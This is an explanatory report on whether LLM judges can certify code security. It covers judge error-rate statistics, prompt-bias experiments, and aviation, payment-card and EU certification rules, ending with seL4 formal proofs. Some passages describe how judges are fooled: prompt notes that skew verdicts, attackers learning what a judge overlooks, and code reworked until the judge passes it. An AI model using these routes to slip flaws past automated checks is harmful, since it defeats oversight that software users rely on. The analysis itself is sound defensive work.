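| Judge with 1% FPR | 200 | over 99% | 94% |

With the original judge, 200 labels and 10,000 automated reviews are less useful than 59 checks by hand. Adding 1,350 clean labels makes the test work, but that brings the total to 1,550 labels, and a team that checked that many random changes by hand would almost certainly pass at either rate. Only the judge with a 1% false positive rate saves any work.

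Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, assuming that it has reviewed a very large number of items. It comes down to comparing how precisely the two methods estimate the true rate R. With m human labels in total, the judge helps if

√[ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/v + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/c ] ÷ (TPR − FPR) < √[ R(1 − R)/m ]

The left side is the uncertainty from the judge's error rates. It grows when the judge flags vulnerable and safe changes at similar rates, because the flag rate then barely depends on how many changes are vulnerable. The right side is the uncertainty from counting vulnerable changes directly. It is small when vulnerabilities are rare, so the judge must be very accurate for the left side to be smaller.

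In the example, the left side of the condition is 2.9 points for the judge with a 10% FPR. At a true rate of 2%, the right side is 1.0 points. This judge fails the condition at every true rate below the 5% limit. For the judge with a 1% FPR, the left side is 0.9 points, and it meets the condition only if more than about 1.6% of the changes are vulnerable. In the table, it still comes out ahead at a true rate of 1% because the condition understates the direct test's safety margin. Even so, a judge generally adds less to a direct count as the share of vulnerable changes falls, which is awkward for security teams.

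The comparison also favours the judge because it treats all 200 labels as equally easy to get. If 2% of changes are vulnerable, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 random changes to find 50 vulnerable ones. A team would more likely take the vulnerable changes from its records of past flaws, which may make the estimated TPR too high, as with Airbnb's test.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Noisy but Valid* compares its test with prediction-powered inference (PPI), a family of methods that use human labels to make the estimate and the judge to refine it. PPI doesn't need the judge's TPR or FPR. It starts with the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then checks whether the judge considers that sample typical:

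estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all items − judge's flag rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers check 200 random changes and find 4 vulnerable, or 2%. The judge flags 25 of the same 200, or 12.5%, but only 11.6% of the full 10,000. The sample probably had a slightly higher share of vulnerable changes than the full set, so PPI lowers the estimate by 0.9 percentage points multiplied by a weight, λ. The original version always sets λ to 1, which gives 2% − 0.9%, or 1.1%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, λ would be about 0.15 and the estimate about 1.9%.

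The choice of weight matters a lot when flaws are rare. At a true rate of 2%, the estimate from 200 human labels alone has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage points. Using this judge with a weight of 1 would raise it to 2.2 points, because most of the difference between the two flag rates is noise from false alarms. With the best weight, this judge would reduce the standard error as much as adding about 27 human labels, and a judge with a 1% false positive rate would reduce it as much as adding roughly 260.

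If the judge is useless, PPI++ should give its verdicts a weight near zero, leaving the estimate from human labels almost unchanged. The test based on error rates has no such fallback and can do worse than the labels alone. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, PPI methods usually recognized good systems more often than the researchers' own test did, especially with poor judges. The researchers still prefer to estimate the TPR and FPR because these help a team understand and choose a judge. Both rates are worth reporting for that reason, but a team can calculate them from the same labels and still use PPI for the decision.

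PPI needs a random sample from the code in question, so the team can't simply add 50 known flaws to the sample. Four vulnerable changes is a small number for choosing a weight or relying on the normal approximation that these versions of PPI also use.

### What the labels have to represent

The test applies to a codebase only if the judge makes mistakes there at about the same rates as on the labelled items. Feng and colleagues assume that both samples are independent random draws from the same population. A team could break that assumption by labelling only short functions because they are quicker to read, or by taking all its clean examples from one well-kept project. Labelling copies of the same code also gives fewer independent labels than there are copies, as with the duplicate reports in Project Glasswing.

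The labels also have to be correct, because reviewers who overlook flaws make the test too lenient. Suppose a judge has a true TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 1%, and reviewers label 1,500 changes as clean. If 30 of those are actually vulnerable, the judge will correctly flag about 27 of them, and the team will count all 27 as false alarms. The measured FPR will be 2.8% instead of 1%. The flag rate the team expects at the 5% limit will rise from 5.5% to 7.1%, which is the rate this judge would produce if 6.9% of the changes were vulnerable. Part of the margin would remain, but it is there to protect against sampling error, and more labels of the same quality would not correct the mistake.

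Feng and colleagues leave tasks where people disagree about the right label for future work. For now, a team could have experts recheck a random sample of its clean labels and see how much the result changes. As with Tencent's alerts, rechecking only the items the judge flagged wouldn't be enough.

A team also shouldn't choose its judge with the same labels it uses for the test. If it tries twenty prompts on 200 items and keeps the best, some of that prompt's apparent quality will be luck. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with a separate set of labels, or using a stricter error level if the team has to reuse the test labels.

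### Testing again after a change

The measured error rates apply only to the model, prompt and kind of code that were tested. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, show how much a small change in the prompt can matter. They gave judges 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. Then they kept the code the same and added short notes to the prompt about the answers.

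One of the judges, a GPT model, chose the correct one of two software tests 77.5% of the time with a neutral prompt. Accuracy fell to 61.0% with a note that the correct answer came with "rich formatting and engaging trivia", and to 62.5% with a note that a well-known model called AlphaCode2 had produced it. When the answers were repairs to broken code, however, the AlphaCode2 note raised accuracy from 82.9% to 86.3%. A team that had tried the note only on repairs would have concluded that it was harmless or even useful.

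Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, was much easier to bias. On code-writing problems, Zhao and colleagues added a note describing the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant. The model then picked the correct answer 92.6% of the time when that answer came first and 8.4% when it came second. Without the note, the figures were 61.0% and 44.3%.

Running the judge twice wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the same note raised the judge's agreement with itself on code-writing problems from 58.6% to 86.1%. The judge was more consistent because it was following the note, but a team that monitored only repeatability would have seen this as an improvement.

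This kind of bias arises more easily when a judge chooses between two answers than when it gives a verdict on one piece of code, and two of the three judges were very small. But real prompts often contain similar notes, such as a commit message that describes a change as a minor cleanup or a scanner's comment that the input has already passed a check. If somebody adds such notes after the test, the measured error rates may no longer apply.

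Jin and Chen's results show how changing the prompt after measuring a judge could let a buggy collection pass. Suppose a team measures GPT-4o with the long prompt, which flags 73.2% of correct programs and all the buggy ones. If the team allows at most 5% buggy programs and uses the 164 correct programs in HumanEval as the clean labels, a collection passes when the judge flags no more than about 69% of its programs. The team then switches to the yes-or-no prompt to save money. With that prompt, the judge flags only 26.2% of correct programs, so it would flag about 62% of a collection in which half the programs were buggy, and the collection would pass.

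An improvement in the judge can cause the same failure. In the earlier example with 1,500 clean labels, code passed if the judge flagged less than 12.6% of it. If a new version of the model cuts the FPR from 10% to 5% and keeps the TPR at 90%, the judge will flag 11.8% of code in which 8% of changes are vulnerable, so that code will pass a test meant to limit vulnerable changes to 5%.

Changes in the code can also make a judge less accurate. Developers might start using a new framework, and the original judge's TPR might drop to 45% on the new code. If 7% of those changes are vulnerable, the judge will flag about 12.5% of all changes and miss more than half of the vulnerable ones. An attacker who learns what the judge overlooks can cause the same drop on purpose.

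Repeating the test after a change of model or prompt takes fairly little work. The human labels describe the code, so they remain valid, and the team only has to run the new judge on the same items and then on the large sample. The team needs fresh labels if it used the old ones to tune the new prompt, or if the code has changed. It should also record the exact model version and the full prompt with each result, so that people can tell later whether the measured rates still apply.

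The test also needs to account for missing verdicts, where the judge gives no usable answer. Qwen3-4B, one of the small models in *Bias in the Loop*, gave a usable answer for only 44% of its inputs, and Zhao and colleagues calculated its accuracy from those alone. If a security judge fails more often on long or complicated changes, leaving out the missing verdicts would remove some of the riskiest code from the test. The simplest solution is to count a missing verdict as a flag in both the labelled sample and the large one.

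### A limit on the rate

Even a correct result does not identify which changes are vulnerable. Suppose the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 400 of the 10,000 changes. That is 4%, just under the 4.1% needed to pass. The best estimate from this flag rate is that about 337 changes are vulnerable and the judge has flagged about 303 of them. The other 34 are among the 9,600 changes it did not flag.

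The team can reasonably say that fewer than 5% of the changes are vulnerable, but not that any particular change is safe, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as approval of individual programs. Reviewing all 400 flagged changes would probably remove most of the flaws, but the statistical test doesn't help find the remaining 34. The test also counts every vulnerable change equally, so it can't distinguish a minor flaw from one that could let an attacker take over the whole system.

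## What certification rules require of automated checks

A statistical test can limit the share of vulnerable changes in a large collection, but a customer usually wants assurance about one product, and somebody to answer for it if that assurance is wrong. Certification is meant to provide both. It is a formal statement by an accountable body that a product meets a defined requirement under stated conditions.

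Suppose an LLM judge reads the code of a password manager and returns "safe". The buyer can't tell which attacks the judge considered, which version it read, or whether it read the whole program. If somebody finds a serious flaw next month, nobody is responsible for the verdict and there is nothing to withdraw. A certificate for the same product would come with:

- a written requirement that the product has to meet
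- a scope, which identifies the version and the parts of the product covered
- recorded evidence that other people can inspect
- a company or public body that answers for the result
- a procedure for withdrawing the certificate

A certificate confirms that somebody has tested the product and that it complies with certain requirements, but the product may still have flaws. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), the law behind Europe's certification schemes, states in its preamble that certification "cannot guarantee per se" that products are secure.

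A tool that only assists a reviewer doesn't need accountability or evidence behind it. If it finds a real flaw, the developers can fix it, and it hardly matters who was accountable for the search. Both start to matter when people rely on the tool's verdict and leave out another check. The aviation industry bases its rules for software tools on this difference.

### Aviation: what the tool replaces

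DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for the tools developers use. Both date from December 2011. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recognises them in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and the FAA, the US regulator, recognises them in *AC 20-115D* (2017). In Europe, a manufacturer may use another method if it provides an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it.

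DO-178C sets objectives for each of four software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. Qualifying a tool means showing that its output can count towards those objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards, explains in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a team has to qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process and nobody verifies the output. Compilers, which turn source code into a program that can run, usually don't need qualification because the team tests the resulting program anyway.

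The work needed to qualify a tool depends on what could go wrong. *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification*, by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, gives the three criteria and the tool qualification level (TQL) for each. TQL-1 is the most demanding level.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
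| Miss an error, where the team also uses the output to justify cutting back some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, where the output counts only for the check that the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. According to the Forum, most tools are TQL-5, and at that level the team can treat the tool as a black box and doesn't need records of its development.

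The middle row matters most for an LLM judge. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* gives the example of a program that checks whether source code follows the project's coding rules. The bottom row applies if the team claims only that the code follows the rules. The middle row applies if the team also claims credit for objectives that the tool doesn't directly verify. For instance, a team might conclude from an analyser's output that division by zero is impossible, and so leave out the safeguard that would catch it in flight. The tool and its output are the same, but an error the tool misses would now do more damage. EASA recommends that developers of level A and B software consider such safeguards, because static analysis or probabilistic arguments alone may not be enough.

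### An LLM judge under the aviation criteria

DO-178C covers safety, not attackers, so applying it to a security judge is only a thought experiment. Suppose a team developing level A software uses an LLM judge to look for memory errors.

| How the team uses the judge | Qualification needed |
|---|---|
| People do every required check, and the judge may add findings | None |
| The judge replaces the human code review for memory errors, and all other checks stay | TQL-5 |
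| Because the judge found nothing, the team also drops some of its tests | TQL-4 |
| The judge rewrites code that it considers unsafe, and nobody verifies the changes | TQL-1 |

The team could avoid qualification in the last three cases by verifying the output. For a tool that might miss errors, though, the Forum specifies that this verification must include confirming the activity that the tool replaced, which rules out partial verification. Besides reading the judge's flags, somebody would have to confirm that the code it passed contains no memory errors, which is the work the team wanted to avoid.

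The confirmation doesn't have to come from a person. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that a team can verify an unqualified tool's output with reviews, analyses or other tools. EVIDENT already works roughly this way, leaving the decision on Android kernel warnings to a conventional analyser. A team could try to qualify the analyser and the checks on the model's harness and leave the model unqualified, but the checks would first need to be more thorough.

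Qualifying the model itself looks much harder, though some of the difficulties are manageable.

A model may give different answers to the same question, dismissing an alert in one run and keeping it in the next. A team could reduce this variation by running its own copy of an open model with the randomness turned off, though the answers could still be wrong.

Under EASA's guidance, a team has to analyse the impact of moving to a new tool version or changing how it uses a tool. For verification tools qualified under the previous edition of the standard, the guidance calls for verifying the tool again or requalifying it after a change. If a model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may decide when the version changes. Keeping a private copy avoids this, but the copy will fall behind newer models. A new prompt would presumably count as a change too, and it should, given how much a single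 added note affected the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested.

A team can specify what a rule checker does more precisely than what an AI judge does. A rule checker has a list of rules, and the team can test each one. "Finds memory errors" is a much vaguer requirement, and a model that catches an overflow in one function may miss the same overflow in another. The team could measure the judge's miss rate statistically, but applicants under DO-178C and DO-330 have to satisfy all the objectives that apply, and these standards have no obvious way to accept a tool known to miss 10% of the errors it is supposed to find.

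The most serious obstacle is how the model was built, and it appears at TQL-4. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009* explains that for TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to develop or verify a tool also need qualification unless somebody verifies their output. For an LLM, that could include the software that filtered the training data and any models that graded its answers during training. It is hard to see how any current developer could qualify all of these.

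An LLM judge might conceivably qualify to replace one check while every other check stays in place, but not to justify dropping a different check from level A or B software. The black-box approach at TQL-5 makes qualifying the judge easier, because nobody has to explain its billions of parameters.

That leniency makes sense in aviation but would be risky in security. An error that a TQL-5 tool misses still has to get past the other reviews and tests, but attackers, unlike ordinary faults, look for gaps between those checks. An AI judge that dismissed scanner alerts could also fall under TQL-5, since it would only automate a reviewer's reading of each alert. In the Tencent test, even the best method would have hidden real bugs, whichever model it used.

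### Payment cards: what an assessor may delegate

Companies that handle payment-card data have to meet security standards from the PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body. Qualified assessors examine each company and report whether it complies. The Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (March 2025) sets rules for assessors who want to use AI. Version 1.0 is still current, and the Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists guidance on AI in assessments among the year's work.

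| AI may | AI must not |
|---|---|
| Review policies, network diagrams, source code, configurations and logs | Decide whether the company meets any requirement, or the standard as a whole |
| Organise data and draft the assessor's working papers | Interpret complex requirements or judge issues that depend on context |
| Schedule, transcribe and summarise interviews | Carry out inspections or on-site evaluations |
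| Suggest wording for the final report | Authorise the release of findings or reports |

The assessor needs the client's consent before using AI on the client's data. The assessor's company should test each AI tool against known benchmarks, run a pilot, and use the tool only for the kinds of evidence it has been tested and approved for. Someone who didn't develop the tool should validate its accuracy.

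The lead assessor and the assessment company are responsible for all errors. The Council reasons that AI is a tool, and "as a tool it cannot be held responsible." The assessor and the company can expect to face consequences if the AI's output has quality problems.

The guidelines are stricter about AI tools that belong to the client. Assessors can't rely on the client's AI to evaluate evidence and have to do their own sampling, examinations and interviews. For example, an online shop couldn't submit its LLM judge's approval of its payment code as proof that it met a requirement.

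These rules put a person in charge of every decision but are less strict about what that person must check. If a model reads 10,000 log entries and highlights 40, an assessor can review everything the model produced without seeing the other 9,960 entries. The guidelines call for comparing AI results with manual assessments, which could catch misses if the company picked entries at random. But they set no sample size or minimum accuracy, so even a careless company could believe it was following them.

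A successful PCI assessment means a company met the standard's requirements when the assessor examined it. The AI guidelines don't change those requirements, and a finding of compliance doesn't mean the company's software has no flaws.

### Common Criteria and the EUCC scheme

The Common Criteria are international standards for evaluating the security of hardware and software. Since 2024 the EU has had its own certification scheme based on them, called EUCC. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which the Commission amended in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Manufacturers can't certify themselves under EUCC. Certification works like this:

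1. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that sets out the security requirements the product claims to meet. It can write its own or follow a certified template for that type of product.
2. It gives a licensed laboratory the evidence for those claims, including details of the source code where necessary.
3. The laboratory tests the product's functions independently and looks for vulnerabilities. Its report contains the findings, the verdicts and the justification for each verdict.
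4. A certification body reviews the results. It checks that the report is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly.
5. If neither has any objection, the certification body issues a certificate, which states whether it covers the whole product or only parts of it.

The certificate normally lasts up to five years. The certification body can review, suspend or withdraw it earlier, and all three parties must keep the documents for five years after it expires.

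Manufacturers are allowed to write their own security targets, so two certified products can meet quite different requirements. A buyer who sees the label but doesn't read the scope could be relying on a certificate that covers only a small part of the product.

The certificate also has a vulnerability analysis level from 1 to 5, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined whether an attacker could exploit the product's weaknesses. Levels 1 and 2 count as "substantial" assurance and levels 3 to 5 as "high". Under the Cybersecurity Act, an evaluation for "high" assurance must include tests against elaborate attacks by people with significant skills and resources. Even a level 5 certificate only describes the product's resistance to attack, so the product may still have flaws.

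The articles on evaluating products and issuing certificates don't mention AI. A laboratory could presumably use a model to look for vulnerabilities, and a confirmed vulnerability would be useful however it was found. A "safe" verdict without reasons would be of little use, because the laboratory has to justify its verdicts and the certification body has to compare them with the evidence. If a model wrote the justification, the certification body would need to check the argument, not just confirm that there is one.

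Software updates are difficult for EUCC because the manufacturer must ensure that the products it sells as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may weaken the assurance in the certificate, and such a change should lead to a new evaluation. A company that releases new code every week may therefore have a certificate for a version that few of its customers still run.

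### The Cyber Resilience Act

EUCC is normally voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess whether it meets the act's security requirements and then sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the manufacturer responsible for the product's compliance. How much outside checking a product needs depends on its type.

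| Type of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A photo editor | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised standards, specifications or certification schemes; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors (software that runs virtual machines) | A notified body, or a certification scheme such as EUCC once the Commission approves it for this purpose |
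| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certification scheme if the Commission has made one compulsory; otherwise the same as class II |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to do these assessments. Manufacturers of open-source products in either of the important classes can do their own assessment, as long as the technical documentation is public.

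For an ordinary product, the act requires the manufacturer to test and review the product's security regularly and keep the test reports, but the self-assessment procedure doesn't specify which tools to use. A company could rely almost entirely on an LLM judge and sign the declaration without an assessor first examining the findings the judge dismissed. The company would be taking a legal risk, because it is solely responsible for the declaration.

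The act requires products to go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. According to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises manufacturers on product safety, the Commission has expressly said that products don't have to be entirely free of vulnerabilities.

The act defines "exploitable" but not "known". If an AI model sends a company 45 reports of flaws, as Anthropic's scanner sent to curl, the company arguably knows about every real and exploitable flaw among them. It would have to sort through the reports before selling the product. If a second model wrongly dismissed a real one, the company would be declaring conformity while it had a description of the flaw. A company that never looked would have fewer known flaws, although the duty to test effectively is meant to prevent this.

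Notified bodies and their staff must not have designed, made or sold the products they assess. This prevents a conflict of interest, but the rule covers people and organisations, so it wouldn't stop a notified body from reviewing a product with the same model that wrote the code. The notified body would still formally count as independent, even though the model might overlook the same kinds of mistakes in both jobs.

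### What the makers promise

Companies that sell automated checks have an interest in making them sound reliable, but they also have to fit them into these rules. LDRA classifies its testing tools as ones that "could fail to detect an error" and that therefore always need TQL-5, whatever the software level. This classification helps sales, since TQL-5 means the least work for the customer, but it also commits LDRA to a limited claim about its tools.

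Fieldguide sells an AI tool for PCI assessments. Its talk for the Council's community, *Revolutionizing PCI DSS Assessments with AI* (2025), tells assessors that AI fits the Council's guidance "if assessors remain responsible." The guidance also requires assessors to make the decisions and validate the AI's output. Responsibility alone doesn't ensure this, because a person can be legally responsible for a report they barely read.

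Another slide in the talk describes AI agents that "plan and execute full engagements", while practitioners govern, train and improve the systems. That would be hard to reconcile with the Council's ban on letting AI decide whether a client meets a requirement, unless a person still made each decision. Fieldguide also lists sampling and quality assurance among the tasks that AI speeds up. Those tasks should reveal the AI's mistakes, so an assessor who gave them to AI would lose much of the protection that human review is supposed to provide. But the talk also recommends cross-checks and peer review.

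The wording of a product's claims can matter as much as the rules. Theori's account of how it verified its findings contains a contradiction. A certification body would have to resolve a contradiction like that before issuing anything, while a customer reading a product page has to notice it without help.

### Should automated evidence count for more?

The simplest argument for giving automated evidence more weight is that there are too few people to do the checking, as the backlog in Project Glasswing shows. The Council notes that some AI systems can find problems in thousands of logs, work that might take a person days. An automated check that sometimes errs is better than no check when nobody would otherwise look.

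Human reviewers also make many mistakes, and certification rules rarely require anyone to measure them. It would be unfair to reject an AI judge for missing 10% of flaws without checking how many the human assessor misses, which can't be determined from the assessor's qualifications and experience.

The best argument for automated checks may be that a team can rerun them on every release, while an EUCC evaluation takes skilled people a long time and covers one version. A weaker check of the version customers run could protect them better than a thorough check of last year's version.

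The Council and the Cyber Resilience Act both make a company or a person answer for an automated tool's mistakes. This addresses the usual objection that a model can't be held accountable because it can't lose its licence or pay a fine. But a wrong "safe" verdict may not come to light for years, and whoever saved money by checking less may have moved on long before then.

A certification body has more reason to be cautious about a judge's untested dismissals than about its confirmed flags. Once somebody has confirmed a flag, the body has little reason to discount it because a model produced it. But it has no good estimate of how often the dismissals are wrong until somebody has carefully checked a random sample of them.

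Certification would also make some of the judge's errors more damaging. If every laboratory used the same model, a flaw it missed would get through all of them, whereas human evaluators at different laboratories make some different mistakes. Manufacturers could also run the model themselves and keep changing their code until it passed, as RuleForge rewrites its rules until the judge accepts them. Some of those changes would fix real flaws, but others would only keep the judge from detecting them.

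Regulators have good reason to accept a model's flags as evidence once someone has confirmed them, and to count its dismissals only when a separate tool or person can check the argument behind them. A machine-checked proof would meet that standard for whatever property it covers, but a confidence score would not.

### Changes in 2026

In 2026 regulators have worked mostly on deadlines and on how the European schemes fit together. In January the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, the legal basis of EUCC, with *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). On 27 July it published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance isn't binding, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), market surveillance authorities and notified bodies are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

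The Commission gives the main dates for the act in the timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | The rules on authorising notified bodies took effect |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers had to start reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| Last quarter of 2026 | The Commission plans a legal act on when an EUCC certificate counts as evidence of compliance |
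| 11 December 2026 | EU countries should have enough notified bodies |
| 11 December 2027 | The whole act applies |

The reporting duty could eventually provide some evidence about missed flaws. Manufacturers must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. If they also recorded which checks had passed the code, regulators could look for AI judges that keep missing the same kind of flaw. The reports will include only flaws that attackers used and somebody noticed, so they can't show how many remain.

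Of the rules described here, only the Council's guidelines deal specifically with AI doing an assessor's work, and they require a person to make every decision. In Europe, the harmonised technical standards for the Cyber Resilience Act could change how much automated evidence counts. If a manufacturer follows them, its product is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. If one of these standards accepted a certain kind of automated test, that test would gain legal weight without any change to the act. Standards bodies are still drafting them, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports that in July the Commission proposed giving those bodies two more months for the standards due in 2026. The manufacturers' compliance deadline hasn't changed.

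## The seL4 kernel: what a proof of security covers

The strongest alternative to a reviewer's opinion is a machine-checked proof. One of the best known is the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can expose every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps this privileged code as small as possible. Even device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

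*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the kernel's C code always follows its specification. The proof covers far more than the analysis EVIDENT uses to dismiss a single Android warning. It rules out whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows and null pointer use, in all the C code it covers.

### From the specification to the machine code

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. Here is how each one describes choosing the next thread (a running strand of a program):

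1. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any thread that is ready to run, or stay idle.
2. The executable specification adds a method. The kernel searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority.
3. The C code carries out that method with pointers and arrays, written for speed.

Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that the lower version never does anything the upper version forbids. They defined a relation R that says when a state of the lower version matches a state of the upper one. They then proved the following for every possible step:

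If R holds between s and σ, and the lower version can move from s to s′, then the upper version can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′.

If the two versions start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps, so a finite proof covers every execution. Dijkstra called for this kind of argument from a program's structure. The proof also holds however user programs behave, even if they are malicious.

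Researchers could then prove security properties about the specification, which is much shorter than the code. Integrity, which means that a program can't change data without authorization, carries over directly to the C code. Confidentiality needed more work, because if the specification lets the kernel pick any ready thread, the C code could base its choice on another program's secret and still obey the specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed such choices from the specification before proving confidentiality.

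In the last step, an automatic tool proves that the kernel's machine code does what its C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

### What a proof checker does

The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and then checks them. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Its designers kept the checking code small, and a separate, simpler program can check the proof again.

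It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof. The checker would give the same result whether a model gave its own proof a 20% or a 99% chance of being correct.

People still have to trust the checker, the specification, and the assumptions about everything the proof leaves out. The checker is the least worrying of the three. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone who doubts the result to look at the assumptions first.

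### The effort behind the proof

In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof had 200,000 lines. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues estimated the effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 |
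| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proving that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

About nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. They estimated that the kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, compared with the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of Common Criteria certification.

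Before the proof, student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof revealed another 144, mostly simple mistakes such as typos, though many of them could crash the kernel or create a vulnerability.

Changing the kernel after verification can take a lot of work. One new system call took a day to write and less than a week to verify, but a change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year because other parts of the proof relied on facts that the change made false. Frequent releases would be difficult, as with EUCC certification.

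### What the proofs assume today

The current list of assumptions is short enough to read in a few minutes:

- The handwritten assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one that stores recent address translations.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right starting state.
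- The team has listed every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory. The checker can't tell whether that list is complete.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly. Drivers for devices that can do this need their own verification.
- For confidentiality, secrets leak only through channels in the model. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes work to add protection against this to the proofs.

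The proofs also apply only to certain configurations. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with two later updates. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the processors with a machine-code proof.

| Processor and configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
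|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes | No | No |

The proofs cover only a single processor core, as Heiser (2026) points out, although work on a version for several cores is in progress. A customer who hears that a product runs on seL4 should therefore ask which configuration it uses.

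### Bugs where the proof stops

In July 2026 the seL4 project released a new version that fixed three security flaws. The release notes, seL4 (2026), rate two of them critical.

One critical flaw let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped, which the kernel didn't check for. The flaw was in every earlier version, including the verified configurations. The proofs didn't catch it because they assume that cache maintenance is correct. A program needed broad permissions to exploit the flaw, and the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems don't grant them.

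The other critical flaw let an attacker run code inside the kernel on 64-bit Intel processors, in a configuration with no proof. The third flaw, of medium severity, let one program on Arm overwrite another program's register value. It also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the kernel switches correctly between programs.

seL4's developers report no functional defects in the verified code since they finished the proof in 2009, but they have found defects in every class of code that the proofs only assume to be correct. That is their own account, but there is independent evidence from CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers spent six CPU-years testing it with randomly generated programs. In early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they couldn't find a case of wrong output code.

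*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three other verified systems, which coordinate data across several machines. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most of the 16 were in the unverified code that connected the protocols to the network and the disk, the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

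### Deciding what to prove

A specification can be wrong too. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is easier to check because it is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. The later security proofs also help by showing that the specification has properties people want. The project still tests verified code, partly to see whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

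Suppose the specification for a file-sharing program requires that only people on a file's access list can open the file. The code could meet this requirement and still put every user on the list for each new file. A proof checker would accept a proof that the code meets the specification, because the specification doesn't state who should be on the list.

seL4 leaves a similar decision to its users. The kernel enforces whatever permissions it receives, and two programs are isolated only if the system's designer doesn't give them write access to each other. On some configurations, a verified tool sets up the permissions from a written description, but somebody has to decide what the description should allow.

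### Security software by AI agents

Proofs take much less work to write with AI agents. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and then on Claude Opus 4.8. A human gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. The tool GNATprove then proved 49,280 claims about the software, which also included one data structure with human-written code.

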